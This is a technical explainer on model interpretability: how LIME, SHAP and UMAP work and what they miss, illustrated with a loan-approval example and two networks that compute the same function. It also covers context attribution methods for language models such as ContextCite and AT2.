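# What SHAP, LIME and UMAP show about a model's decisions, and when explanations from internal features are needed

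## What is being explained: inputs, internal activations and outputs

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies why models produce the outputs they do. This is hard because nobody writes a modern model's rules. Engineers choose a training procedure that adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs fit the data, and researchers have to find out afterwards what the weights compute. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

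Two of the best-known explanation tools score a model's inputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), described in *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018), instead draws points that have hundreds of coordinates as a map, usually a flat one. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to express a larger network's internal numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models and tested the patterns by altering them inside the model.

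### Four questions about one refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to assess loan applications. The inputs are numbers for income, debts, years in work and missed payments. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the results on. These intermediate results are the network's activations. The last layer outputs a single number, and the bank refuses anyone whose number falls below a cut-off. A refused applicant asks the bank why.

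The applicant probably wants to know which inputs moved the output. The answer depends on a reference point, called the baseline. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) note in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that nobody can say how far an input is responsible for an output without first specifying what the input should have been instead. In SHAP, the baseline is the model's average prediction, and the scores add up to the difference between that average and this applicant's output. If the average applicant gets 0.6 and this one gets 0.3, SHAP divides the 0.3 difference among income, debts and the other inputs. LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the complex model's behaviour around this one application and uses the surrogate's weights as scores. Both kinds of score are called attributions.

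A data scientist at the bank might care more about how the model arranges its examples. She could run ten thousand old applications through the network, record the activations and use UMAP to plot each application as a dot, so that applicants with similar activations tend to land close together. The map may reveal a cluster worth investigating, but it gives no attributions. UMAP turns a table of points into coordinates, and the table need not include the loan score. McInnes and colleagues acknowledge that the axes of the map have no specific meaning. They add that because UMAP works from distances between examples, it has no equivalent of the "loadings" that older linear methods use to show how much each original variable contributes to an axis. They recommend the linear methods when that kind of interpretability is critical.

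The model's activations may also contain information that no entry on the form states. For example, some pattern in them might grow stronger whenever an applicant's earnings are unstable. Researchers often test for such information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but Barez and colleagues caution that this alone is not evidence that the model uses it.

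To find out whether the output depends on an internal activation, researchers have to change that activation, run the remaining layers and measure how the output changes. Cunningham and colleagues did this in a small language model with a pattern that activates on apostrophes. When they subtracted the pattern, the prediction that fell most was the "s" after the apostrophe in words like "let's".

### Two meanings of "feature"

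Much of the confusion between these questions comes from two meanings of the word "feature". The literature on LIME and SHAP uses it for a variable that goes into the model, such as an income, a pixel or a word, while the literature on network internals uses it for a structure in the activations. Barez and colleagues count such a structure as a feature only if its activation both predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects the model's behaviour towards that concept. The structure is often a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of many neurons. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The terms "input feature" and "learned feature" distinguish the two meanings. In the loan model, income is an input feature, and the unstable-earnings pattern, if it exists, is a learned feature.

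Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the numbers a classifier processes from the "interpretable representation" that LIME scores, whose units people choose. A text classifier may process long lists of numbers that stand for words, while LIME includes or leaves out whole words. For images, it does the same with patches of similar pixels. The choice of units limits what the explanation can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of important patches can't show that the tone is the reason, because the tone covers the whole image.

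A sparse autoencoder learns feature directions without labels, and people name them afterwards. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes naming them from the inputs that activate them most or from the effects of an intervention. The names are hypotheses. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each learned feature and then predict, from the description, how strongly the feature would activate on other text. For the first five features of one layer, the correlation between predicted and actual activation ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

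### The unit explained and the evidence offered

Anyone who explains the loan decision chooses a unit to explain it by and, independently, a kind of evidence to offer.

| Unit explained | Evidence: a score | Evidence: a measured intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Input feature | A SHAP or LIME value for income | Enter a different income, rerun the model, record the new output |
| Learned feature | An estimate of how much the unstable-earnings pattern contributed to the output | Remove that pattern from the activations, run the remaining layers, record the new output |

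*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for treating the two as independent. It compares methods that score inputs, training examples and internal components, and finds that all three kinds use perturbations, gradients (measures of how sensitive the output is to tiny changes) and linear approximations. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a formula from game theory that averages a part's contribution over all the combinations of other parts it could join. Researchers have computed Shapley values for neurons as well as for inputs.

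An explanation based on a model's internals is not necessarily causal. A score for a learned feature may be a rough, unchecked estimate, whereas rerunning the model with a different income is an experiment. Barez and colleagues call an analysis "mechanistic" only if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions. These analyses belong in the lower right cell of the table. A UMAP plot belongs in none of the cells because it neither scores a part of the model nor measures the effect of changing one.

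### What changing an input can establish

The table's two kinds of evidence are more similar than they appear. LIME and the usual forms of SHAP run the model on altered versions of an input and condense the outputs into one number per input feature. Changing an input is an intervention. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's true income from the number entered in the model's income field. The entered number is a cause of the output, regardless of the economics of borrowing, so LIME and SHAP can yield causal knowledge of the model's input-output function.

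Shapley values can assign credit to an input that the model ignores, depending on how the analyst fills in the inputs that a particular run leaves out. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a model has two inputs and returns the first, ignoring the second. In the data the two are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. If the analyst fills in the missing input with values that are likely given the known one, knowing the second input reveals the first, and the Shapley formula assigns the ignored input half the credit. For an output of 1 against an average of 0.5, that is 0.25. If the analyst instead draws the missing values from the data as a whole, regardless of the known input, the ignored input gets zero.

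Janzing and colleagues hold that only the second procedure is right. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an ongoing dispute in which some researchers want indirect influence to count, and adds that the second procedure can feed the model combinations of inputs unlike any in its data. That objection is reasonable, since a model's response to an absurd application may not show how it treats real ones. But Janzing and colleagues seem to have the better case on the narrow question of what moved this output, because an input that the formula never uses cannot have affected it.

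Neither procedure identifies what causes outcomes in the world. Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg and colleagues show why in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so that they knew every true cause, and trained a model to predict renewals. The SHAP values showed that bug reports raised the model's prediction. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into bugs makes renewal less likely. Customers who need the product more are more likely both to report bugs and to renew, and the model used that correlation. The SHAP values described the model accurately but would have misled engineers deciding whether to fix bugs. Similarly, a negative score for a short employment history describes how the bank's model treats that entry, but is not evidence that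 longer employment would make the applicant more likely to repay.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Input scores also leave out the steps between input and output. A pair of tiny networks shows exactly what goes missing.

This example reduces the loan application to two entries. The first, x1, is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not. The second, x2, is 1 if the repayment record is clean and 0 if not. The output y is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Both networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For example, ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0.

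Network A has two hidden units, h = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and k = x1. Their output weights are 1 and 0, so the output is y = h.

Network B has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Its inputs also feed directly into the output, y = x1 + x2 − 1 + h.

| x1 (steady income) | x2 (clean record) | h in A | k in A | h in B | y in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
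| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two networks give the same output for every pair of real numbers, not only for zeros and ones. Network A outputs ReLU(z) and network B outputs z + ReLU(−z), where z = x1 + x2 − 1. When z is zero or more, ReLU(−z) is zero, so B outputs z. When z is negative, ReLU(−z) equals −z, so the two terms cancel and B outputs zero. In both cases B's output equals ReLU(z), which is A's output.

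The networks have little in common internally. A's hidden unit is active only for applicants who meet both conditions, while B's is active only for those who meet neither, where it keeps the output from dropping to −1. No number of applications and decisions could show which network the bank is running. LIME and SHAP work from outputs, so they give both networks the same scores, but intervening on h would distinguish them.

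The idle unit k shows that a model can represent something its output does not depend on. A probe would recover income perfectly from k. The unit would also affect any map of A's activations, because k alone separates the two applicants who meet exactly one condition, though A refuses both. In B, by contrast, the approved applicant has the same hidden activation as two of the refused ones.

Larger networks behave like this too. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) examines deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU. A random walk through weight settings that produce the same output changes the hidden activations. The resulting networks differ in how easily a linear readout can recover information from their activations and in how sensitive they are to noise.

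The internal difference between A and B need not matter to someone who cares only about outcomes, since the two will never treat an applicant differently. It matters to someone who plans to edit the network or monitor an internal unit for signs of trouble. Internal differences also matter in real models because people can observe agreement only on the inputs they have tried. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with matching behaviour may rely on different things, one on robust patterns and the other on brittle shortcuts. Unlike A and B, models that behave differently on new data compute different functions, and the right extra inputs would reveal this, if anyone knew which inputs to try.

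### Faithfulness against plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. For example, "Your income was too low" is a plausible reason for refusing a loan even if income played no part in the decision. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning.

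Checking whether explanations improve people's work also doesn't show whether they reflect how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached those answers.

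Faithful explanations can look absurd, and are sometimes useful for that reason. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The training data support the explanation, because the word appears in 22% of the examples and 99% of those are in the atheism class.

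Jacovi and Goldberg find that many existing tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. Networks A and B are a counterexample, because they compute the same function in different ways. Under that test, a correct description of their hidden units would count as unfaithful, while identical SHAP scores would pass. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumption without defending it, and they would rather measure faithfulness by degree than as a yes or no. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the different premise that the input-output function is enough to describe what a model does, but interpretability requires understanding the process that computes it. The two positions are compatible if explanations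 can be faithful to different things. A SHAP score can be faithful to the function that A and B share, while the statement "h is active when the applicant meets both conditions" is about the internal process and is true of A but not B.

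## How LIME and SHAP score inputs

LIME and SHAP both rerun the model with parts of the input replaced, but they differ in what they substitute and how they turn the outputs into scores. These choices can change the scores substantially. For the two-entry loan model, which approves only applicants with both a steady income and a clean record, reasonable choices give the steady income a score anywhere from 3/8 to 1.

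### LIME fits a line around one input

Ribeiro and colleagues use LIME to explain how a classifier sorted one newsgroup message. LIME treats the message as a list of the words it contains, makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, and records the probability the classifier gives each copy of belonging to a class such as "Atheism". It then fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that are more like the original. A word's score is its coefficient in that model. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

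In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the complex model, z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy keeps, and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any g that uses more than K parts, so that the reader gets a short list. They set K to 10 in their simulated experiments. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so LIME picks K parts with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients of those parts by least squares.

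The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. For example, the approved loan applicant is (1, 1), a missing entry counts as 0, and the line is fitted to each of the four possible applications once. If σ is very large, all four count equally and the best-fitting line is −1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2, so each entry's score, which is its slope, is 1/2. A smaller σ puts most of the weight on applications close to the applicant's own. With straight-line distance, each score is 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which is 0.73 for σ = 1 and 0.98 for σ = 0.5. As σ approaches zero, both scores approach 1, because this applicant would lose approval by failing either condition alone.

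The wide and narrow fits both describe the model correctly, but over different neighbourhoods, and neither the model nor the data determines which neighbourhood the applicant has in mind. A line can also fit badly. No straight line reproduces a rule that requires both conditions, so the equal-weight line misses all four outputs by 1/4. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that, even close to the input, a model may be too non-linear for any linear explanation to be faithful. They note that LIME can estimate the misfit from its samples and show it to the user.

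### SHAP averages over every order of arrival

Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation: a starting value plus one score for each part that is present. They then looked for scores with three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the scores add up to the model's actual output.
- **Missingness:** a part that is absent from the input scores zero.
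- **Consistency:** if someone alters the model so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other parts are, its score does not fall.

Adapting a 1985 theorem from game theory, they proved that only the Shapley values have all three.

Computing Shapley values requires a value function, v, which gives the model's expected output when only some of the inputs are known. Suppose the four kinds of loan applicant are equally common. Averaging over whatever is unknown gives these values for the approved applicant:

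| Known about the applicant | Expected output, v |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 |
| Steady income | 1/2 |
| Clean record | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 |

Now reveal the two entries one at a time. If income comes first, it raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. If it comes second, it raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. Its Shapley value is the average of the two gains, 3/8. The clean record also gets 3/8, and the scores sum to 3/4, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average of 1/4. For M inputs, the formula is

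φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The equal-weight LIME line lacks local accuracy because it predicts 3/4 for an applicant whose model score is 1. Lundberg and Lee attribute such failures to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb.

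SHAP scores of 3/8 and 3/8 do not show that approval requires both conditions. The model 3/4·x1 + 3/4·x2 − 1/2, in which each condition adds a fixed amount, has the same average output, gives this applicant the same 1 and receives the same SHAP scores. However, it would give 1/4 instead of 0 to someone who met only one condition. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, proposed SHAP interaction values to separate such cases by assigning credit to pairs of inputs as well as to single inputs. In the loan model, each input gets 1/4 by itself and the pair gets 1/4, while in the additive model the pair gets nothing.

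### The baseline is part of the question

The uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen the value function v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, says this choice is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. It concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report them with the scores.

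One such assumption is the baseline. The bank could compare the approved applicant with one particular person instead of the average of all applicants. If that person has neither a steady income nor a clean record, her income and record each score 1/2. If that person has a clean record but no steady income, her income scores 1 and her record scores 0, because the two applications differ only in income.

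| Method and setting | Steady income | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, very wide kernel | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LIME, σ = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SHAP, compared with all four kinds of applicant | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| SHAP, compared with an applicant who meets neither condition | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SHAP, compared with an applicant who has only a clean record | 1 | 0 |

All ten scores are correct for the same decision. Networks A and B would receive identical scores in every row.

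A gradient gives yet another set of scores, 1 for each entry at this point. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared gradients with SHAP and other attribution methods on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard example of chaos. Because the equations are known, the researchers could derive a separate reference answer for each family of methods. They found that the families measure different things and do not approximate one true explanation. A forecaster needs the gradient to learn how an error in today's measurement would spread, while SHAP is better for explaining why today's forecast differs from a typical one.

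### True to the model or true to the data

The four kinds of applicant in the loan example are equally common, so knowing one entry doesn't help predict the other. In real data, entries are usually correlated, and the scores can depend on how the analyst fills in the unknown ones. A conditional value function uses values that are likely given the known entries, while an interventional one draws values from the whole data set.

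The copied-input example of Janzing and colleagues, where f = x1 and x2 always equals x1, shows where the two part ways. For someone with x1 = x2 = 1:

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| v, nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v, only x1 known | 1 | 1 |
| v, only x2 known | 1 | 1/2 |
| v, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Score of x2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The value functions differ only when x2 alone is known, and that difference gives x2 its conditional credit. Janzing and colleagues explain why this credit is consistent with the Shapley guarantee that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. The guarantee applies to the value function v, and the conditional v depends on x2 even though the model f doesn't.

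Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with interventional expectations, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version and wrote partly to dissuade other researchers from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

This example supports the objection that interventional scores depend on unrealistic inputs. If the model were f = x2 instead of f = x1, it would give the same output for every person in the data, and the conditional scores would stay at 1/4 and 1/4. The interventional scores would swap to 0 and 1/2, but only because their calculation includes cases where the two inputs differ, which never happens in real people. Anyone who considers a model's behaviour on impossible inputs irrelevant will see the swap as a flaw, while an engineer who wants to know which input the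 code reads will see it as the correct answer. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the choice between the two kinds of score a "catch-22".

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. Their first experiment used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and a logistic regression that predicts default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and replaced them one by one with the average applicant's values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This result follows nearly from arithmetic, because an input's interventional score in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and setting that input to the mean changes the prediction by exactly that amount.

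Conditional scores worked better in the second experiment. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because conditional scores also give credit to correlated genes that the model leaves out. But they did about as well by fitting an elastic net instead, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and then using interventional scores. That took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

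So the gene experiment supports the conditional version for learning about genes, which is a different task from explaining a model's output. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most uses of explainable AI. Conditional scores may still help an auditor who suspects that a model is using permitted inputs as a stand-in for a forbidden one. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of mortality, that input still received conditional credit because it correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. They add that a plain correlation analysis could find such stand-ins too. The conditional version is also harder to compute, because the analyst has to estimate how the unknown inputs depend on the known ones (*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, 2023).

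### What KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP compute

The Shapley formula needs a value for every possible set of known inputs. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets, so software has to take shortcuts.

KernelSHAP works on any model and reuses LIME's regression. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear fit returns the exact Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and gives each set of s inputs out of M the weight (M − 1)/[C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, while KernelSHAP gives more weight to sets that are nearly full or nearly empty. With 15 inputs, a set of one or fourteen counts 1,716 times as much as a set of seven or eight. The full and empty sets get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model's output and its average output exactly. In the loan model, the two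 scores must therefore sum to 3/4. Each entry known alone adds 1/4, and the fit splits the remaining 1/4 evenly, so each score is again 3/8.

In practice, KernelSHAP fits the line to a random sample of sets, so its scores have sampling error. *Shapley Values* (2025) explains why the estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows, and checks this on a small example. Many implementations pair each sampled set with its complement, the set of all other inputs, which makes the estimates more accurate. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains this by proving that paired sampling is equivalent to fitting a surrogate that also includes interactions between pairs of inputs.

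TreeSHAP, introduced by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, works only on models built from decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the inputs. When a test involves an unknown input, TreeSHAP by default follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training examples took each branch. These averages define the value function, whose Shapley values TreeSHAP computes without sampling. Its running time does not double with each added input. For their kidney-disease data set, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce low-variance scores.

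"Exact" here describes the averaging over orders, not the value function. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show that the default version of TreeSHAP estimates neither the conditional nor the interventional value function, however large the data set. They also built two decision trees that compute the same function but get different input rankings from TreeSHAP.

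The loan rule reproduces the effect. Suppose 40% of past applicants meet both conditions, 40% meet neither, and 10% meet each condition alone. One tree tests income first and then, if the income is steady, the repayment record. Another tests them in the reverse order. Both approve the same people. For an approved applicant, default TreeSHAP on the income-first tree gives income 0.45 and the record 0.15. On the record-first tree the scores are reversed. The interventional version gives each input 0.3 on both trees. A bank that has to tell a refused applicant the main reason for its decision could therefore name a different reason depending on how its software arranged the tree. Default TreeSHAP is an exception to the rule that SHAP depends only on a model's inputs and outputs. Its use of the tree's internal structure is a defect here, because the order of the tests doesn't change the decision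 for any applicant.

### Checking models that use tables of data

A single explanation shows little about a model's general behaviour, so the inventors of both methods also combined many explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues select a small set that covers the most influential inputs without repetition. Lundberg and colleagues plot each input's score for every person in a data set. In a mortality study of 14,407 people, these plots showed that some medical measurements had little effect on average but very large effects on the predictions for a few people.

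Lundberg and colleagues' most persuasive demonstration uses a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. The data covered 147,000 procedures, with 2,185 inputs for each, and they trained the model on the first year and simulated its use over the next three. They applied SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction, so each input's score indicated whether that input made the forecasts better or worse. To test the method, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the simulation. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but the score for one of the rooms changed abruptly when the labels were switched.

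The same plots exposed two problems that nobody had planted. A spike in the score for general anaesthesia led the team to a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's electronic records. The input for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, went from improving the model's predictions to worsening them, and the team traced the change to new technology and staffing in the procedures that treat the condition. In both cases the scores only showed where to look, and the researchers confirmed the cause from hospital information. Input scores are well suited to this task because the columns have clear meanings, the baseline is the model's own past performance, and somebody can check the answer.

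### Tracing a language model's answer to its context

LIME's procedure can be applied to language models almost unchanged. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) introduced context attribution, the task of finding which parts of the text supplied to a model led it to generate a particular statement. An ordinary citation points to text that supports a statement. If a model misreads a sentence and generates a false statement, there may be no supporting text to cite, but context attribution should still find the sentence it misread.

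ContextCite deletes each sentence of the context with probability 1/2, gives the model what remains, and calculates the probability of the original statement. After as few as 32 runs, it fits a lasso regression and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Lasso can work with so few runs because only a few sentences usually matter to any one statement. The regression predicts log-odds instead of probabilities, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. *TracLLM* (2025) notes that ContextCite is a version of LIME that weights all samples equally, like the fit that gave slopes of 1/2 for the loan model.

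Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the statement's probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. With two small language models and three data sets, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. Because ContextCite defines influence as the effect of deletion, these tests show that it estimates that effect well, but not that deletion is the right definition. Two practical results provide evidence that depends less on this definition. A model judged the correctness of its own answers better when given only the top-scoring sentences. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time.

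Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of runs. Deleting one sentence at a time, the simplest procedure, takes one run per sentence. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the results with less computation, partly by using a smaller model in place of the large one. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate all the one-at-a-time effects with a mathematical guarantee, assuming stability. The main weakness of deleting sentences one at a time is that it can miss repeated information, and more runs would not fix this. If two articles in the context give the same date, removing either one may change nothing, so both score close to zero. ContextCite deletes sentences at random, so it sometimes removes both.

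*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that needs no new deletions once it is trained. Language models contain many attention heads, components that assign weights to earlier words when the model produces the next one. Averaging these weights predicts the effect of deletions well for some models and badly for others. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head from deletions on 2,000 training examples, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as accurate as those from many deletions. AT2 uses the attention weights only to predict quickly what deleting text would do, so it still scores inputs.

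The ranking of these methods depends on the test. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies Shapley values to individual words and word fragments, and reports accuracy gains of 11–23% on two data sets. But TokenShapley was the weakest method overall in the tests in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026). In those tests, ContextCite best predicted the effects of random deletions, and AttriBoT was best at finding the one passage whose removal mattered most. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) checks the selected sentences both by keeping only those sentences and by removing them. On one measure of similarity, a version of LIME and a simple string-matching method scored well because they chose sentences that shared words with the output.

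The most serious problem is telling whether a model took a statement from the context or from its training. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues expected that a statement drawn from training would get no attribution to the context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested whether scores from several methods, including ContextCite, could separate passages the model relied on from passages that repeated its existing knowledge. None did better than chance. One likely reason is that a passage can make a statement more probable even if the model would have produced it anyway. A high score is therefore good evidence that a passage affected the answer, but not that the model needed it.

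When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the context may influence the reasoning, which then influences the answer. AT2 can score sentences of the reasoning just as it scores sentences of the context. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the scores for successive steps into a graph, so that the score for a sentence of the context includes its indirect effects. On two question-answering data sets, these scores did better than scores that ignored indirect effects in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. These methods treat the written reasoning as more text for the model to read, and do not examine how the model computes each sentence from the earlier ones.

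## How UMAP draws a map of activations, and what the map distorts

Activations are hard to inspect directly because there are so many of them. If the bank's network has 500 hidden units, ten thousand applications produce five million activations. UMAP turns these into a map by linking each application to the ones with the most similar activations, then drawing each application as a dot on a plane so that linked dots are close together.

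### Linking each point to its neighbours

UMAP begins by finding the k nearest neighbours of every point, for example by straight-line distance between activations. The user sets k through a parameter called n_neighbors, which is 15 by default. Each link from a point i to a neighbour j gets a weight:

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ).

Here d(i, j) is the distance between points i and j, and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP picks each point's scale σᵢ so that the point's k weights add up to log₂(k). Points outside the k nearest get a weight of 0.

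Suppose k is 4 and an applicant's nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weights must add up to 2, which makes them 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. An unusual applicant whose nearest neighbours are at distances 101, 102, 103 and 104 gets exactly the same weights, and so does one whose neighbours are at 10, 20, 30 and 40. The weights therefore do not show how isolated a point is. McInnes and colleagues chose this scaling because they assume that the points cover some curved surface evenly, so they treat a sparse region as one where the unit of distance should be longer.

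The two directions of a link can have different weights, so UMAP merges them:

w(i, j) = w(i→j) + w(j→i) − w(i→j) × w(j→i).

If each weight is the probability that a link exists, the merged weight is the probability that at least one of the two links exists. Weights of 0.54 and 0.30 merge into 0.68. The unusual applicant may be on nobody else's list of neighbours, but her own links keep their full weight and will pull her dot towards the crowd.

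### Arranging the dots

On the map, the similarity of two dots depends only on the distance r between them:

q = 1 / (1 + a × r^(2b)).

The constants a and b follow from the setting min_dist, which controls how tightly dots can pack together. With the default values that Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, give, a = 1.58 and b = 0.89, two dots have a similarity of 0.97 at distance 0.1, 0.39 at distance 1 and 0.08 at distance 3. UMAP's stated goal is to place the dots so as to minimise

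−Σ [w log q + (1 − w) log(1 − q)],

summed over all pairs. The first term pulls linked dots together and the second pushes unlinked dots apart.

Ten thousand applications form about 50 million pairs, so UMAP does not compute the whole sum. It starts from a rough layout derived from the graph and picks links at random, favouring those with high weights. It pulls the two dots joined by each chosen link together, then pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen dots, a shortcut called negative sampling. The steps shrink to zero as the procedure runs. Islam and Fleischer show that this shrinking is essential, because at full step size the pull overshoots when two dots are closer than 1.07 and leaves them further apart. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the average distance between neighbours on the map was 0.56 with shrinking steps and 1.71 without.

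The min_dist setting mainly affects how the map looks, while n_neighbors affects which structures appear on it. A small n_neighbors preserves fine detail but tends to break the data into fragments, and a large one shows the broad layout but averages the detail away. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP with a low n_neighbors on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, it turned the sample's random unevenness into visible structure, even though the points had no groups. They compare this to seeing constellations in the stars, and warn that it happens most with small, noisy samples.

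### What UMAP actually optimises

The shortcut changes the goal. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what the sampling procedure minimises on average. The pull has the intended strength, but the push is far weaker. In the stated formula the push between two unlinked dots has a weight of 1. In practice it has a weight of about

(dᵢ + dⱼ) × m / 2n,

where dᵢ is the sum of point i's link weights, m is the number of random dots pushed against per pull (5 by default) and n is the number of points. For ten thousand applications and 15 neighbours, this is roughly 0.002.

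With so little repulsion, the target similarity for a linked pair becomes w / (w + 0.002) instead of w. Links with weights of 0.16 and 0.54 both get targets above 0.98, while unlinked pairs keep a target of 0. UMAP therefore treats nearly every link as equally strong and loses most of the information in the weights. Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this on gene-activity data from cells of the worm *C. elegans* by reversing the weights, so that each cell's most distant neighbour got the largest weight. The map looked much the same, and if anything slightly better.

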